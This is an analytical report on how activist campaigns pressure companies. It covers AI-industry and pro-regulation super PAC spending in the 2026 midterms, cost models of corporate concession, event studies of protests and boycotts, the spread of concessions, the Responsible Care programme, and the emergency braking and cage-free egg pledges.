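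### One group threatens, another negotiates

These experiments measure public opinion, but a targeted company also cares whether the disruption will stop, so radicals may help a campaign even when the public dislikes them. A group that blocks deliveries or harasses suppliers raises the company's disruption cost, meaning what it expects to lose if the campaign continues. A moderate group can then offer terms the company can accept, and its approval helps the company defend the deal in public. Each group would do worse alone, because managers can ignore a moderate group that threatens nothing and have little reason to settle with a radical group that will never be satisfied.

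The weakness of this arrangement is that the moderates usually can't make the radicals stop protesting. If the protests continue after a company makes a concession, it has conceded without getting the peace it wanted, and other companies will notice. If the moderates do control the radicals, companies are less likely to see them as moderates. A company might also use the negotiations to split the coalition, by conceding just enough for the moderates to leave.

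AI does not fit this model well. Most AI safety organisations that talk to developers would count as moderates, but no radical group has yet shown that it can do serious damage to a developer through protest alone. Local opponents of data centres come closest. They blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count cited by Entrepreneur, though mostly over concerns such as electricity bills and noise.

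### The industry's coalition

AI companies and their investors have organised as well. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network has one arm for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. It copied this model from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to reward friendly legislators and intimidate others.

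Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "consistent national regulatory framework" for AI, which in practice means federal rules in place of state ones (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta has set up a separate super PAC, partly to resist state regulation. The industry has also tried to build a grassroots movement. Leading the Future's non-profit arm claims more than 500,000 supporters and, according to Transformer, spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to find them.

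Its main opponent also relies on AI money. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, backs candidates who favour stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. This gives the pro-regulation side far more money than protest groups have. PauseAI operated on roughly $600,000 in its first few years. Anthropic's donation also invites suspicion that a leading developer wants rules that will suit it. A campaigner quoted in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* would prefer that none of these committees existed, but since they do, wants some of the money to support regulation.

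### The 2026 midterms

The two networks competed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written the RAISE Act, which requires the developers of the most advanced AI to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, which showed that the industry could help defeat a legislator who opposed it. In the backlash that followed, OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said there would be no more money.

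In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

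Public First, which favours regulation, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which supports the industry, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. ynet, citing Politico, gives lower totals of $44.4 million for groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's supporters. By either count, the side favouring regulation was not outspent. Both networks had largely withdrawn from general-election races by the autumn. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of federal records cited by HR NEWS.

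Democrats won both houses, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. Their win may not reflect voters' views on AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of several other issues.

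The votes on data centres themselves were clearer, with residents backing restrictions or rejecting new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state questions with complete counts. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some merely required approval or changed zoning rules. The Center for AI Safety, which supports regulation, cautions that these restrictions may do little about catastrophic risks, because developers can build elsewhere and improve their models without more computing power.

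After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means support from both parties. That makes it fairly easy for the industry to block a federal safety law. But the national framework the industry wants would need those votes too, and until it passes, states can keep writing their own rules.

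## When does a targeted company give in?

Managers facing a campaign compare what the company expects to lose if the campaign continues (the disruption cost) with what it expects to lose by doing what the campaign asks (the concession cost). Luders (2012) uses these two costs in *The Calculus of Compromise* to explain how local civil rights campaigns won concessions in the American South despite organised opposition and hostile white opinion. During the 1960 sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, for example, a Woolworth's manager reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profits for the year. The store eventually agreed to integrate.

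### The basic model

In its simplest form, the model says that a company concedes when

D > C

where D is the disruption cost and C is the concession cost. D includes lost sales, staff time, legal and security bills, and damage to the company's reputation. C includes the expense of changing the product or process, any profit the company forgoes, and the encouragement that giving in offers to the next group with a demand. Both are managers' forecasts, and managers can get them wrong.

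Suppose a campaign wants a food company to stop using an additive. Managers expect that refusing would lose them $4 million in sales and staff time, plus $2 million for each national news story. Replacing the additive would cost $11 million. If they expect three stories, refusing would cost $10 million, so they refuse. If they expect four, it would cost $12 million, so they concede. One more story changes the decision, even without new evidence about the additive. But coverage matters this much only when the two costs are close. If the product depended on the additive and replacing it cost $200 million, managers would have to expect 99 stories before they conceded.

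The example assumes that conceding ends the campaign, but it may not. If managers expect four stories and think conceding would remove only 80 percent of the disruption cost, they would be spending $11 million to save $9.6 million, so they refuse. This is why it matters whether moderates can get radicals to stop protesting.

Baron and Diermeier's model of private politics adds a reward. In the model, campaigners make a demand, threaten harm if the company refuses, and promise something, such as public praise, if it agrees. Praise worth $2 million to the food company would reduce its net cost of conceding to $9 million, and it would concede after all.

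If both sides knew what disruption and giving in would each cost the company, there would be few public campaigns. A company that would lose more from disruption would settle as soon as it was threatened, and campaigners would leave the others alone. So the campaigns that reach the newspapers probably include many in which the two sides disagreed about the costs.

### When the model gets it wrong

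Luders predicts four responses, depending on whether each cost is high or low. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, summarise them as follows:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Follows local custom | Resists |
| **High disruption cost** | Concedes | Wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Turner and De Fazio tested the model on the government of Northern Ireland, which faced a civil rights movement of its own in 1968. One minister, William Craig, had strong reasons both to give way and to hold out, so under the model he should have wavered. He resisted throughout, and continued for years after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion belong in the calculation too.

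The same could be true of a company whose founder takes the campaigners' demand as an insult. Counting the founder's humiliation as a concession cost could make the model fit this case. But if any motive can count as a concession cost, the model can explain any decision after the fact, so it can't predict what a company will do.

Companies also have options between conceding and refusing. McDonnell and King describe how a boycotted firm may dilute the accusation by advertising its good values without mentioning the complaint. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent. After two months, the company declared its support for "traditional American values on television" in newspaper advertisements. A company that does this is trying to reduce the disruption cost without taking on the concession cost.

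### What protest does to a share price

Outsiders rarely know what a company expects a campaign to cost, but they can see its share price, which reflects what investors think its future profits are worth. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule therefore studied how share prices moved around 342 protests against American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Prices fell by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percent, according to Brigham Young University, where King worked at the time.

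King and Soule used an event study, a method from finance that compares a share's return with what one would have expected that day. They first looked at 239 days before the period of interest to see how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated an abnormal return for each day around the protest:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's actual return and M is the market's return. The number b measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. If a is zero and b is 1.2, the share should rise by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. If the share rises by only 0.7 percent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percent, even though its price went up.

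King and Soule added up these daily figures over 26 days, from 20 days before each protest to five days after. They started early because activists often announce their plans in advance. The total averaged −1.03 percent. But 68 of the protests coincided with other company news, such as an earnings announcement or layoffs, and without them the average was only −0.40 percent, so much of the larger figure may have had nothing to do with protest. Over just the day of the protest and the day before, the fall was about 0.3 percent, or $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. This is the more convincing estimate because it was about the same whether or not those 68 cases were included.

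Each extra paragraph of coverage in the Times went with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points, and the typical article had eight paragraphs. Protests about labour or consumer issues went with falls 4 to 5.5 points larger than protests about other things, presumably because investors worry more about unhappy workers and customers. Protests that lasted more than a day also did more damage. Companies that the Times had covered often in the previous year suffered less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

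The number of protesters had no statistically significant effect on the share price, nor did the number of organisations involved or an accompanying boycott. King told BYU that investors therefore seem to respond more to what they learn about a company from a protest than to any immediate loss of revenue.

That may be right, but these null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 7 percent of the protests came with a boycott, and the estimated effect of a boycott could be anything from an extra fall of 2 points to a gain of 6. Larger protests were associated with larger falls, but this could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a small protest can hurt a company if a newspaper covers it at length. Larger protests did not get noticeably longer articles in this sample.

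King and Soule did not record whether any of the companies changed their behaviour, so their results are evidence about the disruption cost but not about the decision to concede.

### Boycotts and concessions

King later studied how companies decide whether to give in to boycotts. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) reports his view that the typical boycott has little effect on a company's sales, even though campaigners usually call one to reduce them. Shoppers buy out of habit, and boycotters may never have been customers. For example, animal rights activists who boycott KFC probably weren't buying much fried chicken before.

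A boycott can damage a company's reputation. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) covers 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, each reported by at least one of five national newspapers. Religious grievances were the most common, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination and the environment. The targeted companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.46 percent over the day of the boycott announcement and the next day.

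The size of that first fall depended on the company and hardly at all on the campaign. Larger companies lost more, while companies with plenty of spare cash or a high place in Fortune magazine's ranking of admired companies lost less. Campaigners had more influence over how much further coverage a boycott got. Boycotts by large organisations got about ten times as much as those by informal groups, and demonstrations and celebrity support also helped.

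Admired companies lost little at first, but continued news coverage exposed them to further losses. Those at the top of the Fortune ranking got 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked companies. When the boycott was next in the news, the share price fell by about another 0.7 points for every article that had already appeared.

When the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney in 1997 over its record of hiring Latino executives, local politicians joined in and national newspapers kept covering the story. Disney's sales held up, but its shares fell about 3.5 percent below their expected level. The company eventually promoted eight Latinos to senior positions, and the coalition ended the boycott.

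About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). King counted a concession if, within six months, the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. Companies were more likely to concede when newspapers published more articles about the boycott. They were less likely to concede when the boycott named several companies, perhaps because each could wait for the others to act first. Companies with spare cash were slightly more likely to concede, even though the boycott had cost them less at first. Perhaps they could more easily afford what the boycotters wanted.

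It is less clear whether coverage persuades managers directly or by lowering the share price. King argues that it does both. He reports that a fall in the share price predicted a concession until he accounted for coverage, after which the effect became negligible. But the estimate for the share price is the same to two decimal places in both analyses. It was barely significant by a lenient statistical standard at first, and no longer significant once he included coverage. So coverage may matter independently of the share price, but this comparison doesn't show that the share price is unimportant.

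King (2008) found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that media coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had already declined. In the model, the same coverage raises the disruption cost more for these companies. This is compatible with King's advice, as reported by the Kellogg School, that highly admired companies should concede early because they attract so much coverage, since a company can be widely admired and still have slipped recently. In the 2011 analysis, a company's place in the ranking did not significantly predict whether it conceded, so a recent decline may matter more than its current rank.

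King's two boycott studies cover the same years and rely on the same kind of newspaper reports, so they do not independently confirm each other. In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) studied which combinations of conditions went with success in wide-ranging campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. Extensive protest helped campaigners when the company was highly visible, and when the protest came with media scrutiny or supportive government action. They also found several routes to success, which suggests that media coverage helps but isn't essential.

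### What a campaign can leave behind

A campaign that wins no concessions at first may still make the company more likely to give in later. To test this, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They focused on two ways companies manage their image: setting up a board committee on social responsibility and publishing a social responsibility report. Over the period, the share of companies with a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to about 26 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

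Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals in one year were more likely to take these steps the next year. McDonnell and colleagues regard the steps as defensive rather than as concessions, since activists had seldom asked for them. None of the shareholder proposals in their data requested a committee. There were 194 that requested a report or a fuller one, but only three companies published their first report in the year after receiving such a request.

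McDonnell and colleagues measured how open a company was to activists by how it handled shareholder proposals on social issues. A company scored 1 if it agreed to carry out every proposal, and −1 if it asked the financial regulator for permission to keep every one off the ballot. Letting shareholders vote counted as neutral. They then paired each company that had adopted a committee or report with one that seemed about equally likely to do so that year but had not. This gave them 121 pairs.

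Companies that adopted a committee or report became more open than their counterparts and were still more open four years later, though part of the difference arose because the counterparts became less open. The likely explanation is that a report gives outsiders information to use against the company, while a committee makes some directors responsible for the issue. Kellogg Insight adds that companies often have to hire experts to write the reports, sometimes including former activists. These experts may make the next demand easier for the company to accept, because they have already done some of the work and want the company to agree.

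Nike, the researchers' main example, denied responsibility for years for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999. In 2001 it created a board committee and began publishing a report. By 2015 it had agreed to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted over two decades.

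The pairing accounts for differences that the researchers could measure, such as size, media attention and earlier treatment of activists, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a new chief executive who wants both a committee and better relations with campaigners. An outside rating of companies' social performance did not improve more for the adopters than for their counterparts. McDonnell and colleagues use this to argue that a general improvement in behaviour doesn't explain why the adopters became more open. But this also means the adopters became more willing to agree with activists without any sign in the ratings that they behaved better. The same pattern would appear if companies adopted a policy on paper without changing their daily practice, which is known as decoupling.

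Shareholders and outside protesters may influence different people. A 2012 study by Ion Bogdan Vasi and King found that shareholder activism made companies seem riskier, but outside protest did not. In Kellogg Insight, King attributes this to analysts' belief that shareholders have inside knowledge. The finding is compatible with the falls in share prices around protests, since a price can dip for a few days without analysts changing their view of a company's long-term risk.

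### Do these results survive selection?

If campaigners pick companies that are about to give in anyway, their campaigns will look more effective than they are. King and Soule found that protesters favoured companies that were large, performing poorly or already familiar with protest. They then adjusted their estimates for each company's likelihood of becoming a target, and the results barely changed. King did much the same for boycotts. These adjustments can't account for private information, such as a tip from an employee that the board is divided, and they help only if the researchers have correctly modelled how campaigners choose.

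Selection can also make campaigns look weaker than they are. A company that gives in after a private phone call never appears in a study of boycotts, so the studies may leave out the easiest victories. In the 300-company study, the companies that resisted shareholder proposals faced the most boycotts and proposals, so activists were not targeting only companies that were likely to give in.

A quarter of the boycotts that reached the national press won a concession. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since most attract no attention at all. McDonnell and colleagues searched press releases as well as news reports and found a similar rate, with 22.4 percent of 210 boycotts winning a concession. But a group that can issue a press release against a Fortune 500 company is still better organised than many. King argues, reasonably, that leaving out unreported boycotts makes his estimates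 of what attracts coverage conservative, but this doesn't correct the success rate.

The event studies are better at separating a protest from other influences on the share price. They compare each company with its own past, allow for movements in the market and, in the stricter versions, exclude days with other company news. These steps don't rule out the possibility that a more serious scandal produces both longer articles and larger losses. Ruling that out would require coverage that varies by accident, as when an unrelated disaster pushes a protest off the front page. None of these studies uses such variation, so the evidence for the central claim, that coverage itself makes companies concede, is correlational, though with sensible controls.

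Even a genuine concession may be minor. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35 percent more with minority businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a carmaker very little, yet in a count of concessions it weighs as much as abandoning a profitable product. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to campaigns that demand a change in an industry's default practice, which usually costs much more. Two decades of research have not settled whether movements improve how companies behave. Davis, King and Soule, who did much of that research, reviewed it together and could not agree.

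The evidence is also old and almost entirely American. The newest data in the main studies are from 2009, and King and Soule warn that their findings may not apply in countries such as Germany and Japan, where companies give more weight to groups other than shareholders. The media have changed too. In 2017 King told Northwestern IPR that he had never seen so many boycotts announced in so short a time, and wondered whether their effect was being diluted. He thought that a targeted company might do better to "wait it out", because the public can't focus on any one controversy for long. We can't tell from these studies whether that was good advice for OpenAI when it faced a boycott of ChatGPT in 2026.

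If King's suspicion is right, the disruption cost of a typical boycott has fallen, and campaigners need pressure that continues after news coverage ends. A shareholder can resubmit a proposal the following year, and a large customer can make the demand each time its contract is up for renewal.

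## How does one company's concession become the norm, and does practice follow?

When one company gives in to a campaign, its competitors may see no reason to follow. McDonnell's *Do social movements improve corporate behavior?* describes how campaigners boycotted Disney in 1995 for giving health benefits to the partners of gay employees, and how others targeted United Airlines two years later for not offering them. A manager at another large company could reasonably have concluded that either choice was risky.

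Benefits for gay couples spread anyway. *Working It Out* (2004) reports that no major American corporation offered them in 1990 and that about 40 percent of the Fortune 500 did by early 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples* reports that more than half did by 2006. Companies were evidently not just following the law, since the same article reports that voters and lawmakers in 45 states had registered their opposition to gay marriage.

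### Which companies do others copy?

*The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Briscoe and Safford, 2008) traced the spread of these benefits through the Fortune 500 from 1990 to 2005. It found that mainstream companies adopted them widely only after companies known for resisting activists had done so. The title refers to President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, which surprised other governments and led them to open relations with China too.

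They argue that managers who saw a resister adopt the benefits could infer that the practice was no longer controversial. Employees who wanted the benefits then had a better argument. Employee groups directly made adoption more likely in companies prone to activism, while in mainstream companies they made managers more responsive to what other companies had already done.

The baby bottle campaign is compatible with this, since other retailers ignored Whole Foods' example but changed at about the same time as Wal-Mart. That could also be because Wal-Mart is much bigger than Whole Foods, or because governments were involved by then.

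Changing public attitudes could explain the Nixon effect instead. Attitudes to gay people changed a great deal between 1990 and 2005, and a company that dislikes activists may adopt a practice only once the controversy has faded. Its adoption would then be a sign of the change rather than a cause. Partner benefits also did not require companies to change their products, so the pattern may not hold for a practice that is expensive to change.

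How campaigners win a concession also seems to affect whether it spreads. Forrest Briscoe, Abhinav Gupta and Mark Anner (2015) studied the spread of the practice of punishing suppliers over sweatshop conditions. In McDonnell's summary, organisations that had not been targeted were less likely to adopt the change voluntarily when campaigners had won it elsewhere through confrontation. A likely reason is that onlookers can attribute such a concession to pressure, so they learn nothing from it about whether the practice is worthwhile.

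Confrontation can still frighten other organisations into acting. *Friend or Foe*, by Odziemkowska and Zhu, cites the same 2015 study as evidence that organisations respond when activists target others. The two findings are compatible if protests spread change by making other organisations fear they will be targeted next, while voluntary adoption spreads it by example. Fear presumably works only while campaigners seem able to target more organisations.

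A resister's adoption influences other companies the most, but a resister is unlikely to change without a fight, which may make its example less persuasive. McDonnell suggests that collaborating with companies may be better for changing a whole industry, though campaign groups that do so risk their own reputations.

### Codes, ratings, suppliers and laws

Companies imitate a concession one at a time, but a trade association can adopt a code and make it a condition of membership. Nash observes that environmental codes have emerged in industries that people see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Companies in such industries have a shared reputation to protect. But an association that wants to keep its members also has a reason to write a code they can all accept. Outsiders therefore help create some standards, as investors did with the mine-waste standard.

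Ratings spread a practice by making it part of a score that companies already want. The Corporate Equality Index, for example, scores large American employers on their treatment of gay and transgender staff. When the index began to count health benefits for gender transition, companies without them stood to lose the advantages of a good score. Ghosh (2021) followed 456 Fortune 500 companies from 2008 to 2017 and found that those affected by the change were among the most likely to adopt the benefits. Pressure from the workplace movement largely explained early adoptions, while employees inside the company and imitation mattered more later. A rating like this lets campaigners raise the standard without starting a new campaign, but it has little effect on a company that doesn't care about its score.

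Suppliers can spread a practice without anyone else deciding to adopt it. If a factory changes its process for one large customer, it may sell the new version to everybody, because running two production lines costs more. By 2012 a new bottle maker would have struggled to buy polycarbonate resin for baby bottles. Auditors who inspect for several customers also spread practices, because they use the same checklist at each site. Forest certification and the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety both depend on shared inspection.

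A law is usually the only route that reaches companies with no famous customers, no rating and no wish to join an association.

### Adopting a code without following it

All of these routes can spread a policy faster than the practice it describes, a gap known as decoupling. Managers may adopt a code cynically, or adopt it sincerely but never give their plants the money or instructions to follow it. Counting signatories can't detect either problem, so researchers have to measure the practice itself and compare companies that signed with similar ones that didn't.

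*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, is the classic test. They studied Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. The association later became the American Chemistry Council, which petitioned the FDA over baby bottles.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1984, a disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public mostly did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so an accident at a careless company could damage the reputation of careful ones too.

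Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which comprised ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices without setting specific targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and nobody else had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

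### What happened to the pollution?

King and Lenox could test the programme because American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The number of participating companies in their data grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Because these were mostly large companies, they owned about a third of the plants.

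Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, since some are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that companies must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then calculated:

relative emissions = E − E*

Here E is a plant's weighted emissions and E* is the emissions expected from a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry, in that year. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average of its plants' results, with larger plants given more weight.

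Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. Companies with a pollution problem had more reason to join, so this difference alone is weak evidence about the programme. The stronger evidence is that members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, even after King and Lenox accounted for size, public visibility and how dirty the companies had been.

The study also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it made members worse.

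The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. The faster improvement came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members improved at about the same rate as before. A before-and-after comparison of the whole industry would therefore have made the programme look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside attention towards companies that hadn't joined. They also describe how a shared code can act as a smokescreen by making good and bad companies look alike, so that outsiders no longer know which ones to pressure.

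Later research made the pollution result look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of lost progress.

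But the same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3 percent reduction. A different method, which matched similar plants, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 per 100, which would still save $180 million a year.

The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense given who is harmed. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, so managers want to know how to prevent one, and a trade association is a good place to learn. Routine emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary code may work well when it helps companies do what they already want to do, but poorly when they have to make sacrifices for others.

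### Does outside checking fix it?

King and Lenox thought effective self-regulation might need sanctions from informed outsiders. They pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose safety institute could share its findings with a government regulator with the power to shut down a plant.

The chemical industry partly took this advice. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that after some initial resistance the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that fell short. King thought the changes seemed to have helped. But *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 plants inside and outside the programme between 1995 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification, introduced in 2005, had no statistically significant effect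 on accidents.

Checking could still be useful. Accidents were the area where Responsible Care already seemed to work, so there may have been less left to gain, and the study did not test pollution. What an auditor checks also matters, because an auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without certifying that it has less waste.

Some companies adopt no code and advertise their good values instead, as Burger King did. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that targeted companies significantly increased their public claims of good works, such as charitable giving. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media coverage and when the company had a better reputation to protect. Companies that already made many such claims also tended to add more, but those that also had a high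 reputation seemed to feel protected and responded less. The study counted announcements, so it doesn't show how much good the companies did. But a campaign that judges its success by how generous the target has become may be mistaking the company's defence for progress.

### A pledge that carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of American sales promised in March 2016 to make it standard on nearly all their new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

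In its first count, NHTSA reported that only four of the 20 automakers had made autobrake standard on more than half of their 2017 models. But IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) found that all 20 had reached the 95 percent target by the August 2023 deadline. Some reached it only in the final year, when General Motors went from 73 to 98 percent and Porsche from 70 to 96 percent. Automakers had until 2025 to equip heavier vehicles, and General Motors had so far equipped just 6 percent of its own.

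Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent in a study, described by Automotive Dive, that linked carmakers' data on 98 million vehicles to police reports of about 21 million crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the reduction rose from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. Versions that detect pedestrians cut crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

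These figures measure the effect of the brakes, not of the pledge. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes by 2025, but some carmakers would surely have fitted the system anyway, since it improved their safety ratings and buyers liked it. The late rush by General Motors and Porsche is the best sign that the deadline itself had some effect.

The safety criterion was also easy to meet. IIHS tested cars at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and a car could pass by slowing by 10 miles per hour in either test. A car could therefore hit the obstacle at 15 miles per hour in the faster test and still count towards the pledge.

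### Why were the egg pledges harder to keep?

At about the same time, animal welfare groups were persuading American food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and finished about two years early. Many other restaurants and grocers set a deadline of 2025. Walmart, the country's biggest grocer, set a goal in 2016 but made it depend on supply, price and customer demand, which gave it a lot of leeway to miss the goal.

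About 40 percent of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024, according to government counts, up from roughly a tenth when the main wave of pledges began. That was a large change for an industry that had used cages for decades, but there were still far too few cage-free hens to supply every company that had made a pledge.

The two changes involved different kinds of costs. A carmaker adds sensors and software to a vehicle it already controls, and can advertise the result. A grocer has to wait for farmers to build new barns, then sell shoppers a more expensive egg every week while a cheaper one sits beside it. McDonald's had an easier task than a grocer because customers buying a breakfast sandwich do not choose the egg.

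The carmakers and the food companies both had long deadlines, but the carmakers shared one deadline and one test, and they submitted annual figures that IIHS and NHTSA published with each company's name. The food companies made separate promises with different wording, and campaigners had to press many of them for progress reports.

The carmakers also faced a regulator that could impose a rule on the whole country. The egg buyers faced no comparable prospect of a federal rule, although some states passed their own. California has required eggs sold there to come from cage-free hens since 2022, so part of the national increase is due to law rather than to the pledges. We can't tell from only two cases that differ in so many ways which difference mattered most, but cost seems the most likely.

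### Can pressure make the change cheaper?

Carmakers could promise automatic braking because the technology already existed. In other industries, a company may have to invent something before it can change its default practice, and campaigns might encourage that invention.

In a draft paper on climate change, Odziemkowska and Zhu studied 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups over 25 years. They matched companies that activists had confronted, or worked with, to others that had similar environmental records and dealings with the movement. Companies that faced boycotts, protests or similar tactics applied for 7 percent more climate-related patents the following year. Those that collaborated with environmental groups had 12 percent more novel patents.

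One explanation for why attacks and partnerships affect companies differently draws on studies of how people take risks. Managers under attack expect a loss and are more willing to gamble on research to avoid it. Managers in a partnership see a possible gain and are more cautious, but the partner gives them access to ideas from outside the company.

Companies patent many things they never use, so a patent doesn't show that practice has changed. Companies can also change their practice without patenting anything. When Starbucks worked with an environmental group to reduce the waste from double cups, it settled on a cardboard sleeve that anyone could buy. Matching companies on past behaviour also can't rule out that activists picked those that were already about to invest in climate research. But if the result holds up, it suggests that pressure on one company could help an entire industry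 change, by producing technology that makes the concession less expensive for the others.

### Do voluntary standards help or block a law?

The optimistic view is that a voluntary standard makes a law easier to pass. It shows that the change is feasible, gives officials a tested requirement to copy, and gives companies that already comply a reason to want their competitors bound by it too. The baby bottle rule is an extreme case, since the industry itself asked for it.

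The pessimistic view is that companies adopt voluntary standards to prevent laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the economics in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Fighting for a law is expensive, so people who would benefit from one will organise only if

L − V > K

where L is what the law would be worth to them, V is what companies already do voluntarily, and K is the cost of organising. Suppose a pollution law would be worth $10 million to the public and the campaign for it would cost $4 million. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth $6 million, the law would add only $4 million, and the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. If organising cost $9 million, improvements worth $1 million would be enough.

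In this example the public gets $6 million after costs whether or not it fights for the law, and the companies do better if it doesn't, because they avoid the strictest requirements. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett therefore argue that heading off a law can sometimes leave everyone better off. They also found that toxic emissions fell more where membership in conservation groups was higher, as we would expect if companies were responding to the threat of regulation.

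But the argument assumes that the voluntary improvements are real. If the public believes companies have changed when they haven't, it may give up on a law and get nothing in return. Andrew King reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern, but the pollution figures suggest that this reduction in concern may not have been justified.

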